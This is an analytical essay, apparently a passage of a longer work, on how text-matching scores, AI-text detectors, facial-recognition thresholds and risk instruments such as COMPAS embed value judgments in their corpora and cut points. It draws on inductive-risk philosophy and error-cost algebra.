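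### How a text-matching tool arrives at a percentage

Products differ in detail, but the basic method is much the same. The company collects sources and builds an index, which works like the index of a book but lists short strings of words instead of topics. When a student submits an essay, the tool cuts it into overlapping strings, looks each one up, and extends every match in both directions for as long as the essay and the source agree. It merges overlapping matches so that no word counts twice, drops the matches that the teacher's settings exclude, and divides what remains by the length of the essay:

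similarity percentage = 100 × matched words left after exclusions / total words in the file

The University of Waterloo (2023) describes this division in its guidelines for students and warns them that no percentage is "safe".

Turnitin's *How exclusion filters refine the Similarity Report* lists filters for reference lists, quotations, sentences with citations, and short matches. Turnitin uses machine learning to identify citations and references. If that system is unavailable, it uses headings instead, and stops counting matches at a heading such as "references" and resumes at one such as "appendix". The filter for short matches hides any match under eight words, and teachers can raise that minimum but not lower it. Queen Mary University of London leaves the filters for quotations and references off by default, and teachers cannot change these settings once students have started submitting,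 according to its *Excluding references and quotations from Turnitin reports*. Students can apply filters to their own view of a report, but Turnitin's *Using exclusions and filters* explains that this does not change the official score.

Suppose Eva, a student, submits a 2,000-word essay. It contains 160 words of properly marked quotations from websites, a reference list with 140 words that also appear in other papers, and 60 words of stock phrases, each under eight words. Eva also copied 300 words without credit from a thesis in another university's archive.

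| Reference corpus | No exclusions | Quotations, references and short matches excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages and journals | 360 words, 18% | 0 words, 0% |
| Web pages, journals and the thesis archive | 660 words, 33% | 300 words, 15% |

The 18 percent in the first row contains nothing wrong, while the 15 percent in the second row is all copied. A teacher who saw only those two numbers would worry about the wrong report. All four figures are correct, and conditional neutrality holds in every cell.

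Turnitin gives similar examples in its guide. A student who pasted in part of a website scores 20 percent, and a student who quoted several sources correctly scores 22. Another student's interview-based study scores 53 percent, which is over her institution's limit, because nobody excluded the quotations and bibliography. In a third example, Eric submits his classmate Jane's paper as his own and scores 25 percent. When Jane submits it a few days later, she scores 100 percent because Eric's copy is now in the corpus. Turnitin can catch this by checking all the papers again after the deadline, but only if the teacher has chosen the right settings. These details matter where a rule attaches penalties to the score itself, as India's national regulations do.

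### What the tools find and what they miss

Foltýnek, Dlabolová and colleagues (2020), in *Testing of Support Tools for Plagiarism Detection*, tested 15 tools on documents they had deliberately plagiarized in eight languages. They copied some passages word for word, replaced words with synonyms in others, and paraphrased or translated the rest. Two or three people read each report and scored the tool from 0 (it found one sentence or less) to 5 (all or almost all of the copying). *A Survey of Plagiarism Detection Systems* (2022), which extended the work to French and Arabic, called the 2020 study arguably the most thorough comparison published so far.

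The 15 tools averaged about 2.5 points for English, 1.5 for Slovak and 1.3 for Czech. The table gives results for three of the better ones.

| | Turnitin | Urkund | StrikePlagiarism.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Latvian | 1.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Slovak | 1.7 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Czech | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Wikipedia | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Open-access papers | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Student theses | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

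Some of these gaps clearly come from the corpus. No tool found the Slovak paper, although it was in an open-access journal. Only StrikePlagiarism.com, a Polish product, found a Czech thesis that had been on a university's website since 2010. Only Urkund found an open-access book in Turkish, which a Turkish tool missed. But the averages also include paraphrases and translations, and text may be harder to match in languages whose word endings change a lot. The test is also somewhat unfair to Turnitin, because Foltýnek and colleagues left out documents behind paywalls after another company complained about Turnitin's exclusive access to publishers' databases. The results date from 2018 and 2019, and several companies said they had since made improvements.

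Disguising copied text made it much harder to detect, even when the source was certainly in the tool's corpus. Turnitin scored 4.9 for text pasted from Wikipedia, 4.2 when the testers swapped in synonyms and 2.0 when they paraphrased it. Almost no tool detected translated text, except where the reference list matched.

A student who copies an entire paper that nobody has indexed will therefore score zero, while a biology student who copies nothing can easily score higher. Suppose her 2,000-word report contains 20 sentences like "We centrifuged the samples at 10,000 g for 10 minutes and discarded the supernatant." Each has 14 words, so the filter for short matches does not remove it, and in a heavily indexed field each probably occurs somewhere in the corpus. If they all match, her score would be 14 percent. Foltýnek and colleagues found that false positives spoiled the reports of four of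 the 15 tools, and they attribute many such errors to common phrases. They advise companies to "lose the single number" and instead report measures such as the longest match and the number of matches.

A source missing from the corpus can let someone get away with copying, but it does not put a false match in an innocent student's report. When the tool reports a match, the teacher can open the source and see whether the student copied a paragraph or merely used a routine sentence about centrifuges. This is the best argument for treating text-matching as measurement, but it holds only if someone checks the source.

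### Detectors have no source to show

An AI-text detector cannot offer that check. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, points out that essays by language models are often original compositions with no close match in any database. As *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes, a detector can give a probability but no evidence that anyone could check. Bassett, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Heads we win, tails you lose*, give this as one reason universities should not use detectors at all. Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade building plagiarism tools, makes the same contrast in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, though he now sells a rival product that documents the writing process.

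AI-text detectors still have a reference corpus, but it consists of samples. Developers of the most common type train a classifier on texts by people and texts by language models to tell them apart. Other detectors use perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives each word that actually comes next a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, and if the probability is one in fifty, it is 50. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, so these detectors flag predictable prose. What counts as predictable depends on the corpus used to train the language model.

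The samples can fit the task well or badly. Hao, who works for the testing organization ETS, trained detectors on essays that people and various GPT models had written on two topics from the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Each detector was very good at spotting essays by the model whose writing it had trained on. Hao also describes a tool that restores something like the source text in a plagiarism case. Its operators have a language model write perhaps 200 essays on each exam question, then look for overlaps with what candidates submit, so an examiner can compare the two texts side by side. This works only when the questions are few and fixed in advance, so it would be little use for a history seminar in which students choose their own topics.

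### Writers who are not native speakers

In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran 91 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, through seven detectors. Do's *AI detectors and the fairness gap* recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of them as AI-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Liang's 2025 thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*, reports that the TOEFL essays that all seven detectors flagged had unusually low perplexity. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT make the vocabulary sound more like a native speaker's, and flagged more of the eighth-graders' essays after ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary. Students could therefore lower their risk of being wrongly flagged by running their own writing through a chatbot.

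The study was small, and its two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language. Turnitin replied that its own detector had a significant gap only for texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. The seven detectors are old, so the 61 percent figure doesn't show how current products perform.

Later research suggests that the gap is real but varies greatly between detectors. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, about a quarter of them English learners. Twelve of the 16 rated the learners' essays as more machine-like on average. The effect was usually small, and only four detectors showed one that met both of the study's tests for a meaningful effect. More accurate detectors tended to be less biased. Desklib, the most accurate, had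 a gap of 0.001 between the two groups' average scores. The largest gap, 0.18, came from a detector that did slightly worse than chance at telling human from machine text.

Two features of Stowe and colleagues' analysis make its results harder to interpret. They held perplexity constant when estimating the effect of being an English learner, which removes part of that effect if detectors flag learners because their prose is predictable. The data also included 9,443 essays by non-white learners but only 1,221 by white learners. Seven detectors flagged non-white learners significantly more often than other pupils, and only one did so for white learners, but a gap of the same size is less likely to reach statistical significance in a smaller group.

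*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) used 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, each in two versions, before and after a professional editor had corrected the English. On the manuscripts from before ChatGPT, which people had almost certainly written themselves, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The highest rates partly reflect the use of the same cut point, 0.5, for every detector. Editing raised the false positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT from 25 to 32 percent and lowered that of MAGE from 17 to 8 percent. The author and the argument were the same in both versions, so the detectors must have been responding to style, and they differed in which style they were more likely to classify as human.

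Park and colleagues did not test commercial products, which may do better. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) summarizes a 2025 audit by Jabarian and Imas, who tested four detectors on 1,992 excerpts from six everyday genres. The open systems misclassified up to 78 percent of the human texts as machine output. When the auditors allowed at most 0.5 percent false positives, only one commercial detector could still detect much of the machine text.

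*Are GPT detectors fair?*, from tidymodels, points out that whether a detector is fair depends on what people mean by fairness. As with COMPAS, error rates alone do not answer that question.

### Generative models as a yardstick of originality

In copyright disputes, a reference corpus could help decide which parts of a work are unprotected. Scheffler and colleagues left it to the two sides to agree on this unprotected background. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2024), in *Copyright Regenerated*, propose using generative models to measure some of it. Courts already give weaker protection to common expressions. One US court let a defendant copy the phrase "You've Got to Stand for Something" from the plaintiff's song because it had become a cliché. Generative models tend to reproduce whatever was frequent in their training data, so Hacohen and Elkin-Koren infer that an element a model readily produces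 is probably common and should get little protection. They suggest that courts, copyright offices and people negotiating licences could use scores based on this idea.

Hacohen, Haviv and colleagues (2024) demonstrate the method in several small experiments in *Not All Similarities Are Created Equal*. They trained an image model from scratch on 10,000 pictures that each contained either two or ten circles, then had it generate 1,000 more. Most of these had about two or ten circles, though some had other numbers. They also deleted part of a picture and had an existing model fill the gap. Given a photograph of a dog on a bench, the model restored the bench but not the dog. Given René Magritte's painting *The Son of Man* without the apple that hides the man's face, it painted a face, even when the researchers supplied the title. Because the model filled in the bench and the face but not the apple,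 the measure classes benches and faces as generic and Magritte's apple as original.

The test on idioms was less successful. GPT-2, an early language model, completed "put words in someone's" with "mouth" at a probability of 0.74, but it continued "play it by" with "yourself" rather than "ear". A court that relied on that result would conclude that a common idiom was original. A newer model would probably do better, but the example shows that a low probability can reflect a weak model or a prompt with too little context rather than an original expression.

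An element may also be frequent either because thousands of people thought of it independently or because thousands copied one person's popular work. Hacohen and colleagues recognize part of this problem and say that developers may have to remove duplicates and pirated copies from the data. Identical files are easy enough to remove, but if a poem has inspired a thousand parodies, someone has to decide whether to count them as separate works or as copies of one, and the poet's score could depend on that decision.

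The proposal also explicitly requires that the data "reflect the actual cultural state" of the field. An embroidery pattern that every family in a valley has used for two centuries might hardly appear online. A model trained on web images would rarely produce it, so it would score as highly original. A fashion company that put the pattern on a dress could cite the score to claim strong protection, perhaps even against the families. The pattern resembles the Slovak journal's paper, which was freely available but missing from every index. Hacohen and colleagues want the score to inform judges rather than replace them, so a judge who knew the valley's embroidery could correct it, but one who didn't would have little reason to doubt it.

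### Would a larger corpus solve the problem?

Defenders of these tools can reply that these problems call for better data, and they are partly right. Indexing Slovak journals would catch people who copy from them. Training a detector on the right samples also helps. Jiang and colleagues, whose work Hao cites, trained detectors on essays by people who had taken the same test and found no bias against the non-native speakers among them.

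For text-matching, though, a larger corpus also produces more innocent matches. Suppose a standard sentence has a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in any given paper. The chance that at least one paper contains it is about 10 percent in a corpus of 10,000 papers and over 99.99 percent in a corpus of a million. The biology student's score would rise as the company added journals, even if she never changed a word, and a university that kept its limit at 15 percent would in effect make its rule stricter every year.

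More data may not help detectors much either if they only detect predictable writing. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) examines whether trained detectors only measure how typical a text is. If so, some people who write typical prose will always be at risk of being wrongly flagged, however many samples the developers collect.

Even a representative reference corpus requires a choice about which group it should represent. Suppose a developer tests a detector on a perfectly representative sample of students at American colleges, 5 percent of whom are non-native speakers. If the detector wrongly flags 15 percent of the non-native speakers and 0.25 percent of everyone else, its overall false positive rate is about 1 percent, which the developer can truthfully advertise. At a university where half the students are non-native speakers, the same detector would wrongly flag almost 8 percent of honest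 work. Giving both groups equal weight in the test would reveal the problem, but the sample would then no longer represent American students, so the developer has to decide whether to represent students as they are or to protect the smaller group.

The dates of the texts in a reference corpus also matter. Developers cannot assume that an ordinary essay written since late 2022 is free of AI text. They can use older essays, which miss any later changes in how people write, or essays from supervised exams, which differ from coursework. For an originality score, someone must also choose between the works that existed when the author was writing and the works that exist now. An author who coined a phrase in 1960 that later became common would look original against the first corpus and generic against the second. Even if both corpora were complete, a court would still have to decide whether the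 author should lose protection because the phrase became common.

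## Error costs and the choice of a threshold

Even a detector trained on an ideal corpus would sometimes mistake a student's own prose for a machine's. Raising the threshold makes that mistake rarer but lets more machine-written essays through, so whoever sets it has to decide which mistake is worse. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis and the harm each mistake would do. They were debating whether scientists can leave such decisions to other people long before AI detectors went on sale.

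### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

In 1953 the American philosopher Richard Rudner published a short paper whose title states its conclusion: "The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments". His argument goes like this:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. No amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
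4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of their job.

Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) illustrates the fourth step with two factory products. Tests on a sample make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus, and equally probable that a batch of roller-skate bearings has no defects. It could be reasonable to ship the bearings but hold back the vaccine, because a bad vaccine does far more harm.

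Jeffrey agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises but rejected the first premise. The evidence could be good enough to give the vaccine to pet monkeys but not to children. A scientist who declared the batch safe once and for all would have to apply one standard to both, and it would be wrong for at least one of them. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. They should give the doctor and the vet the same probability that the batch is safe and let each weigh the consequences.

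Jeffrey's view is the philosophical form of "AI measures, humans decide", and it suits software better than it suited the scientists of 1956. He admitted that physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them, whereas many statistical models produce a probability for every case. A recidivism score, like the vaccine, also has several uses.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5, which could also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. How much it matters in practice depends on how wrong the number could be. If a firm reports a 50 percent chance of a new arrest when the true figure is 48, the error would change few parole boards'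 decisions. But if the firm's records come from a different state or decade, the figure could be off by 20 points, and a firm that publishes it anyway has judged it accurate enough for parole decisions.

### Can careful reporting keep values out?

The philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's side of the debate in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*. She argues that scientists can make consequential mistakes well before they reach a conclusion. Her best-known example concerns rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes the chemical look more dangerous than leaving them out. A probability calculated from the counts already reflects those decisions, and few officials who read it will know about them. A clerk who decides whether an ambiguous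 police record counts as an arrest is making the same kind of decision.

Douglas also argues that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but may not replace evidence. A firm that worries about needless imprisonment could reasonably demand more data before calling anyone "high risk", but it could not justify lowering a prisoner's score just because it opposes prison.

Katie Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* focuses on people who advise governments. They usually have to report on a scale that someone else has chosen, such as "likely" or "very likely", and their own beliefs rarely fit it exactly. An adviser whose opinion falls between two categories must pick one, and the possible consequences give her a reason to prefer one over the other. Steele's argument applies easily to COMPAS, which reports ten deciles and three labels, but it has less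 force against software that reports an unrounded probability.

The German philosopher Gregor Betz defends the value-free ideal by recommending hedged reports. In his view, scientists who are unsure of a claim can weaken it until no reasonable person would doubt it, for example by giving a range or stating their assumptions. Accepting the weaker claim then takes no more of a value judgment than accepting an everyday fact. Instead of reporting that a prisoner has a 50 percent chance of a new arrest, the firm could say that between 45 and 55 percent of past prisoners with his score faced one within two years.

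A sufficiently hedged statement may be useless. A parole board can do little with a risk estimate of "between 5 and 95 percent", so someone has to decide how much certainty to give up for a narrower range. Betz can reply that a firm could publish several ranges with different levels of confidence, so his defence seems to work for instruments that only report. But software that puts students on a list for investigation, or prisoners in a category with legal effects, has to either include or exclude each person and can't hedge that decision.

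The philosopher Justin Biddle has applied this debate to recidivism tools, including COMPAS and the *Loomis* case. He uses a broader term, epistemic risk, for the risk of error at any stage of producing knowledge. He argues that machine-learning systems contain values much as human decisions do, because designing them involves trade-offs that data cannot settle. Reducing false positives, for example, usually means accepting more false negatives. People made these trade-offs, as a defender of the instrument could point out, but they were often developers rather than the judges and legislators implied by the slogan.

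### From error costs to a cut point

If officials can say how bad each error is, some simple algebra gives them a cut point. Jeffrey compares actions by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose a case has probability p of being positive, meaning that the prisoner will be arrested again or that a machine wrote the essay. A false positive costs C<sub>FP</sub>, a false negative costs C<sub>FN</sub>, and correct decisions cost nothing. Then:

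expected cost of flagging the case = (1 − p) × C<sub>FP</sub>

expected cost of not flagging it = p × C<sub>FN</sub>

Flagging is the better choice when the first cost is smaller than the second, which happens when:

p > C<sub>FP</sub> / (C<sub>FP</sub> + C<sub>FN</sub>)

The threshold is 1/5, or 0.2, if a false negative is four times as bad as a false positive, and 4/5, or 0.8, if a false positive is four times as bad as a false negative. Only the ratio matters, so the threshold can be set without assigning a monetary value to a month in prison.

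In the example of Ross's state, the instrument rated 40 of the 100 prisoners "high". Half of them were arrested again, compared with about 17 percent of the other 60. If wrongly releasing a prisoner is four times as bad as wrongly holding one, the threshold is 20 percent, and the state should hold the "high" group and release the others. If wrongly holding a prisoner is four times as bad, the threshold is 80 percent, and the state should release everyone, even though the instrument and its scores are the same.

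The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the cost ratio that a threshold implies. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, cite an American guideline that recommends considering preventive drugs for women whose five-year risk of invasive breast cancer exceeds 1.66 percent. If the formula captured everything that mattered, this threshold would imply that failing to treat a woman who gets cancer is about 59 times as bad as treating a woman who would have stayed healthy. The real calculation is more complicated, partly because the drugs don't prevent every cancer. In law, a standard of "more likely than not" corresponds to a threshold of 0.5 and treats the two errors as equally bad. The old maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer corresponds to about 0.91, if the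 ten-to-one ratio is read as a ratio of costs. An institution that picks a threshold without discussing costs therefore still implicitly commits itself to a ratio.

So far this fits Jeffrey's division of labour well, because the model supplies p and officials supply the costs. Dominitz and Manski show why the two tasks are harder to separate when the model is wrong. Suppose officials want to act whenever the risk is above 20 percent, but the model estimates 15 percent for a group whose actual risk is 25 percent. They will leave that group alone, contrary to their own values, unless they lower the threshold to correct for the error. The best threshold then depends on the model's errors as well as on the costs, so Dominitz and Manski study how to choose the model and the threshold together. In their simulations, wrong models often did little harm if the planner chose suitable thresholds and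 could safely assume that risk never falls as a measured characteristic rises. Officials may thus manage with an imperfect model, but they need to know more about it than the probabilities it produces.

Money and staff can influence the choice of a threshold more than either kind of error. *Operationalizing Fairness* (Singh, Kalita and Singh, 2026) proposes calculating one threshold from ethical weights and another from the number of cases an institution can handle, then using the stricter of the two. In tests on several datasets, the capacity limit determined the result in more than 80 percent of the configurations, though that share depends on how tight the limits were. Capacity limits themselves often reflect earlier value judgments. For example, a legislature that funds 50 more treatment places allows a lower threshold, even if nobody mentions error costs.

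### How many accused students are innocent?

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 student essays, catching 85 percent of the machine-written ones and wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. As the cheating rate changes, the number of false accusations stays fairly stable, but the share of accused students who are innocent varies greatly.

| Machine-written essays | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Innocent share of the accused |
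|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (100 essays) | 85 | 99 | 54% |
| 5% (500 essays) | 425 | 95 | 18% |
| 20% (2,000 essays) | 1,700 | 80 | 4% |

In the middle row, 95 of 520 accused students are innocent, so a flagged essay has an 82 percent chance of being machine-written. That is just above the threshold of 0.8 for a university that considers a false accusation four times as bad as a missed case. Such a university could barely justify punishing students on the flag alone, and one that followed the ten-to-one maxim could not. Neither university would know which row of the table applied to it, because nobody has a reliable count of undetected cheating.

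The error rates in the example are roughly those Turnitin gave in 2023, when it said it let about 15 percent of AI writing go undetected to keep false positives below 1 percent. That priority is a judgment about the relative harm of the two mistakes. Many teachers would probably agree with it, but the company made it before any particular university had considered the question.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose a way for institutions to make this judgment themselves. An institution first sets a policy cap, the highest false positive rate it will tolerate. Each detector's threshold is then adjusted until its false positive rate on a sample of human writing is within the cap. This is more useful than asking every company for a threshold of 0.5, because detectors score text on different scales. Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap in education,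 so that students who only use software to correct their grammar are unlikely to get into trouble.

Their audit paired the human passages with matching ones by four language models and showed that the trade-off is much steeper for some detectors than for others. The table gives the results for two thresholds. The missed passages in the table are those by Claude Opus 4.

| Detector | Human passages flagged at 0.1 | At 0.9 | AI passages missed at 0.1 | At 0.9 |
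|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.10% | 0% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.71% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.27% | 0.11% | 29.9% | 42.4% |

With Pangram, two people who disagreed strongly about the harm of a false accusation could choose very different thresholds and still get nearly the same results. This supports the neutrality defence, because the better an instrument separates human from AI passages, the less its results depend on the values behind the threshold. With OriginalityAI, the same disagreement would change the outcome for about one in eight AI passages.

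Even under a 0.01 percent cap on false positives, Pangram missed only about 1 percent of the text from most of the models. But the audit's 1,992 human passages included no student essays, and they are too few to confirm that a detector meets such a strict cap. A detector with a true false positive rate of 0.15 percent would have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of them, yet it would wrongly flag about 14 of the 9,500 honest essays in the example.

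To compare the detectors at their best, Jabarian and Imas also used a standard statistical method that maximizes the detection rate minus the false positive rate. This method gives equal weight to a percentage point in either rate. If 5 percent of 10,000 essays are machine-written, one point of the detection rate represents 5 essays, while one point of the false positive rate represents 95 honest students. A university that used this method would in effect treat one missed essay as seriously as 19 false accusations.

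To measure a detector's error rate, someone has to decide which verdicts count as errors. Some detectors can return a verdict of "Mixed", and Epoch AI, a research group, counts that verdict as a miss when a machine wrote the whole text. A university that investigated every "Mixed" verdict would count those cases as caught, so the same detector would have a lower miss rate.

### The dispute over COMPAS

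ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, started the best-known argument about who bears an instrument's errors. Its reporters compared defendants' scores with new charges over the following two years. They treated a decile score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, which included "medium" scores as well as "high" ones. Among defendants who were not charged again, 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants had scored 5 or more. Among those who were charged again, 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants had scored below 5.

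Northpointe replied that its scores meant much the same thing for both groups. By ProPublica's own count, among defendants who scored 5 or higher, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants went on to reoffend. This share is the positive predictive value, or PPV. ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures were both correct.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how the two sets of figures are connected. Let p be the base rate, FNR the false negative rate and FPR the false positive rate. The instrument correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the wrongly flagged share of the whole group, and dividing by 1 − p gives their share of the people who did not reoffend:

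FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. The table uses a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 for two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
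| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

In Broward County the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants. Putting these rates into the formula with each group's PPV and false negative rate gives the false positive rates that ProPublica reported, 45 and 23 percent.

Making the instrument more accurate for the first group could equalize the rates in the table. If it wrongly flagged only 86 people there and still correctly flagged 300, the false positive rate would fall to 17 percent. But a flagged person would then have a 78 percent chance of reoffending in the first group and only a 60 percent chance in the second. The conflict disappears only when base rates are equal, when prediction is perfect, or in trivial cases such as an instrument that never flags anyone.

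The theorem applies equally to a human judge who sorts defendants into two categories and to a scale that never uses race, so it does not show that anyone put racial values into COMPAS. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) found in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that a model using only a defendant's age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. An age-only model can produce a gap in error rates if one racial group is younger than the other. The theorem also does not show that every gap is unavoidable, since a more accurate instrument could reduce both groups' error rates.

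The theorem does rule out calling an instrument neutral on the grounds that it treats groups equally in every respect. A developer or a court has to decide which kind of equality matters most, and the cost formula makes that choice clearer. If an error does the same harm whatever the person's race, the formula gives everyone the same threshold, and false positive rates will usually differ between groups. Equalizing those rates with separate thresholds would mean weighing false positives against false negatives differently for each group, and US law forbids such thresholds in employment testing. The theorem also takes the base rates as given, so choosing a different outcome to predict, such as convictions instead of new charges, could change how much the kinds of equality conflict.

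Rudin and colleagues think the argument about fairness has distracted people from COMPAS's secrecy. They tried to reconstruct its formula and found that the score apparently does not fall in a straight line with age, contrary to the company's documentation. A separate ProPublica analysis, which found that Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar records, had assumed a straight line. The reconstruction is uncertain because Rudin and colleagues had none of the data on work, education or drug use that go into the score. That uncertainty supports their main point about secrecy, since nobody would have had to guess if the company had published the formula.

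### British police raise and lower a threshold

British police forces can search about 19 million custody photographs for a face captured by, for example, a shop's security camera. They make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software gives each photograph a similarity score and returns those above a set threshold. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images, and published the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). In the table, a false match means the software returned someone when the person searched for was not in the database.

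| Threshold | Correct person found | False matches, all searches | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women produced false matches almost 100 times as often as searches for white women. At 0.9 there were no false matches, but the software found the right person for 98 percent of the photographs of Asian volunteers, 91 percent for white volunteers and 87 percent for Black volunteers. The threshold therefore determines how many errors the software makes and whether the difference between groups appears in false matches or missed matches.

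Drawing on internal documents, Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025) that police chiefs had learned of the technology's bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56 to 14 percent. The council reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads.

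That drop does not measure how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been false. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about 7 percent of the correct matches. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, and blurred images from security cameras may get lower scores, so the police's loss of correct matches could have been much larger. The police could have estimated it by checking a sample of the discarded matches. Without such a check, the 14 percent figure is not enough to establish whether the higher threshold was harmful.

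Officials refused to tell the reporters which threshold the police now use. The Home Office said that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99 percent of searches when that person is in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where racial differences in false matches are large. The Home Office has bought replacement software that it says the police can use without significant differences between groups.

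People chose this threshold, as the defence of neutral measurement requires, but they did so in private. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the data regulator's deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told her office about the bias earlier. Thresholds for live cameras, which scan passers-by, are sometimes easier to find. Biometric Update reports that London's police have used 0.64 since July 2024 and that Essex police have used a score of 55, though police can lower such thresholds without asking a judge. In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced plans for an independent watchdog.

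The cost of a false match also depends on what the police do with it. The Home Office defends the system by saying that trained officers review every match and look for other evidence before they act. If they always did, a false match would mostly waste police time, and a low threshold would be easier to justify. But police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). When investigators treat a match as evidence, a false one can lead to the arrest of an innocent person, so C<sub>FP</sub> is higher and the threshold should be too.

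## Cut points that have legal force

No Act of Parliament sets the similarity score that the British police use. Other laws refer to scores or measured amounts, but they differ in how much they specify.

The US First Step Act requires officials to rate every federal prisoner as a "minimum", "low", "medium" or "high" risk and gives benefits to the first two groups, but it does not set the scores that separate the categories. The Attorney General decides where "medium" begins and can change that cutoff without asking Congress.

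India's University Grants Commission set percentage thresholds in its 2018 plagiarism regulations. As issued, they impose no penalty on a thesis with similarities of up to 10 percent. Above 10 and up to 40 percent, the student has up to six months to submit a revised version. Above 40 and up to 60 percent, the student cannot resubmit for a year, and above 60 percent the university cancels the student's registration. A lecturer whose publication has similarities above 60 percent must withdraw it, loses two annual pay rises and may not take on new research students for three years.

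The regulations exclude references, attributed quotations and common or coincidental wording of up to 14 consecutive words from the percentage. But each university chooses its own software, which determines the reference corpus. Suppose Eva's essay, which had 300 words from an archived thesis, had been an Indian dissertation. After the exclusions, it would score 15 percent at a university whose software included that archive and 0 percent at one whose software didn't, so she would face a penalty only at the first. The regulations also define plagiarism as passing off someone else's work or ideas as one's own, while the percentages count matching text. A student who translated an entire foreign thesis and submitted it as their own would clearly meet the definition but could score below 10 percent.

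Germany's 2021 law on the copyright liability of online platforms protects users against overzealous filters by presuming that some uploads are lawful, partly on the basis of physical quantities. To qualify, an upload must contain less than half of someone else's work (except images, which may appear whole), combine it with other material and earn no significant income. It may use at most 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of an image. Longer extracts can qualify if the user marks them as permitted, for example as parody. The platform must normally leave a qualifying upload online until it has dealt with any complaint. A 2020 draft had allowed 20 seconds, 1,000 characters and 250 kilobytes, but the government lowered all three limits after protests from the creative industries.

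| | First Step Act | Indian regulations | German law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the text fixes | Category names and benefits | Percentages and penalties | Seconds, characters, kilobytes and a presumption |
| What it leaves open | The scale, weights and cut points | The software, corpus and most settings | How to find and time a match |
| Who can change results without changing the text | The Attorney General | Each university or its supplier | The platform, to a small extent |

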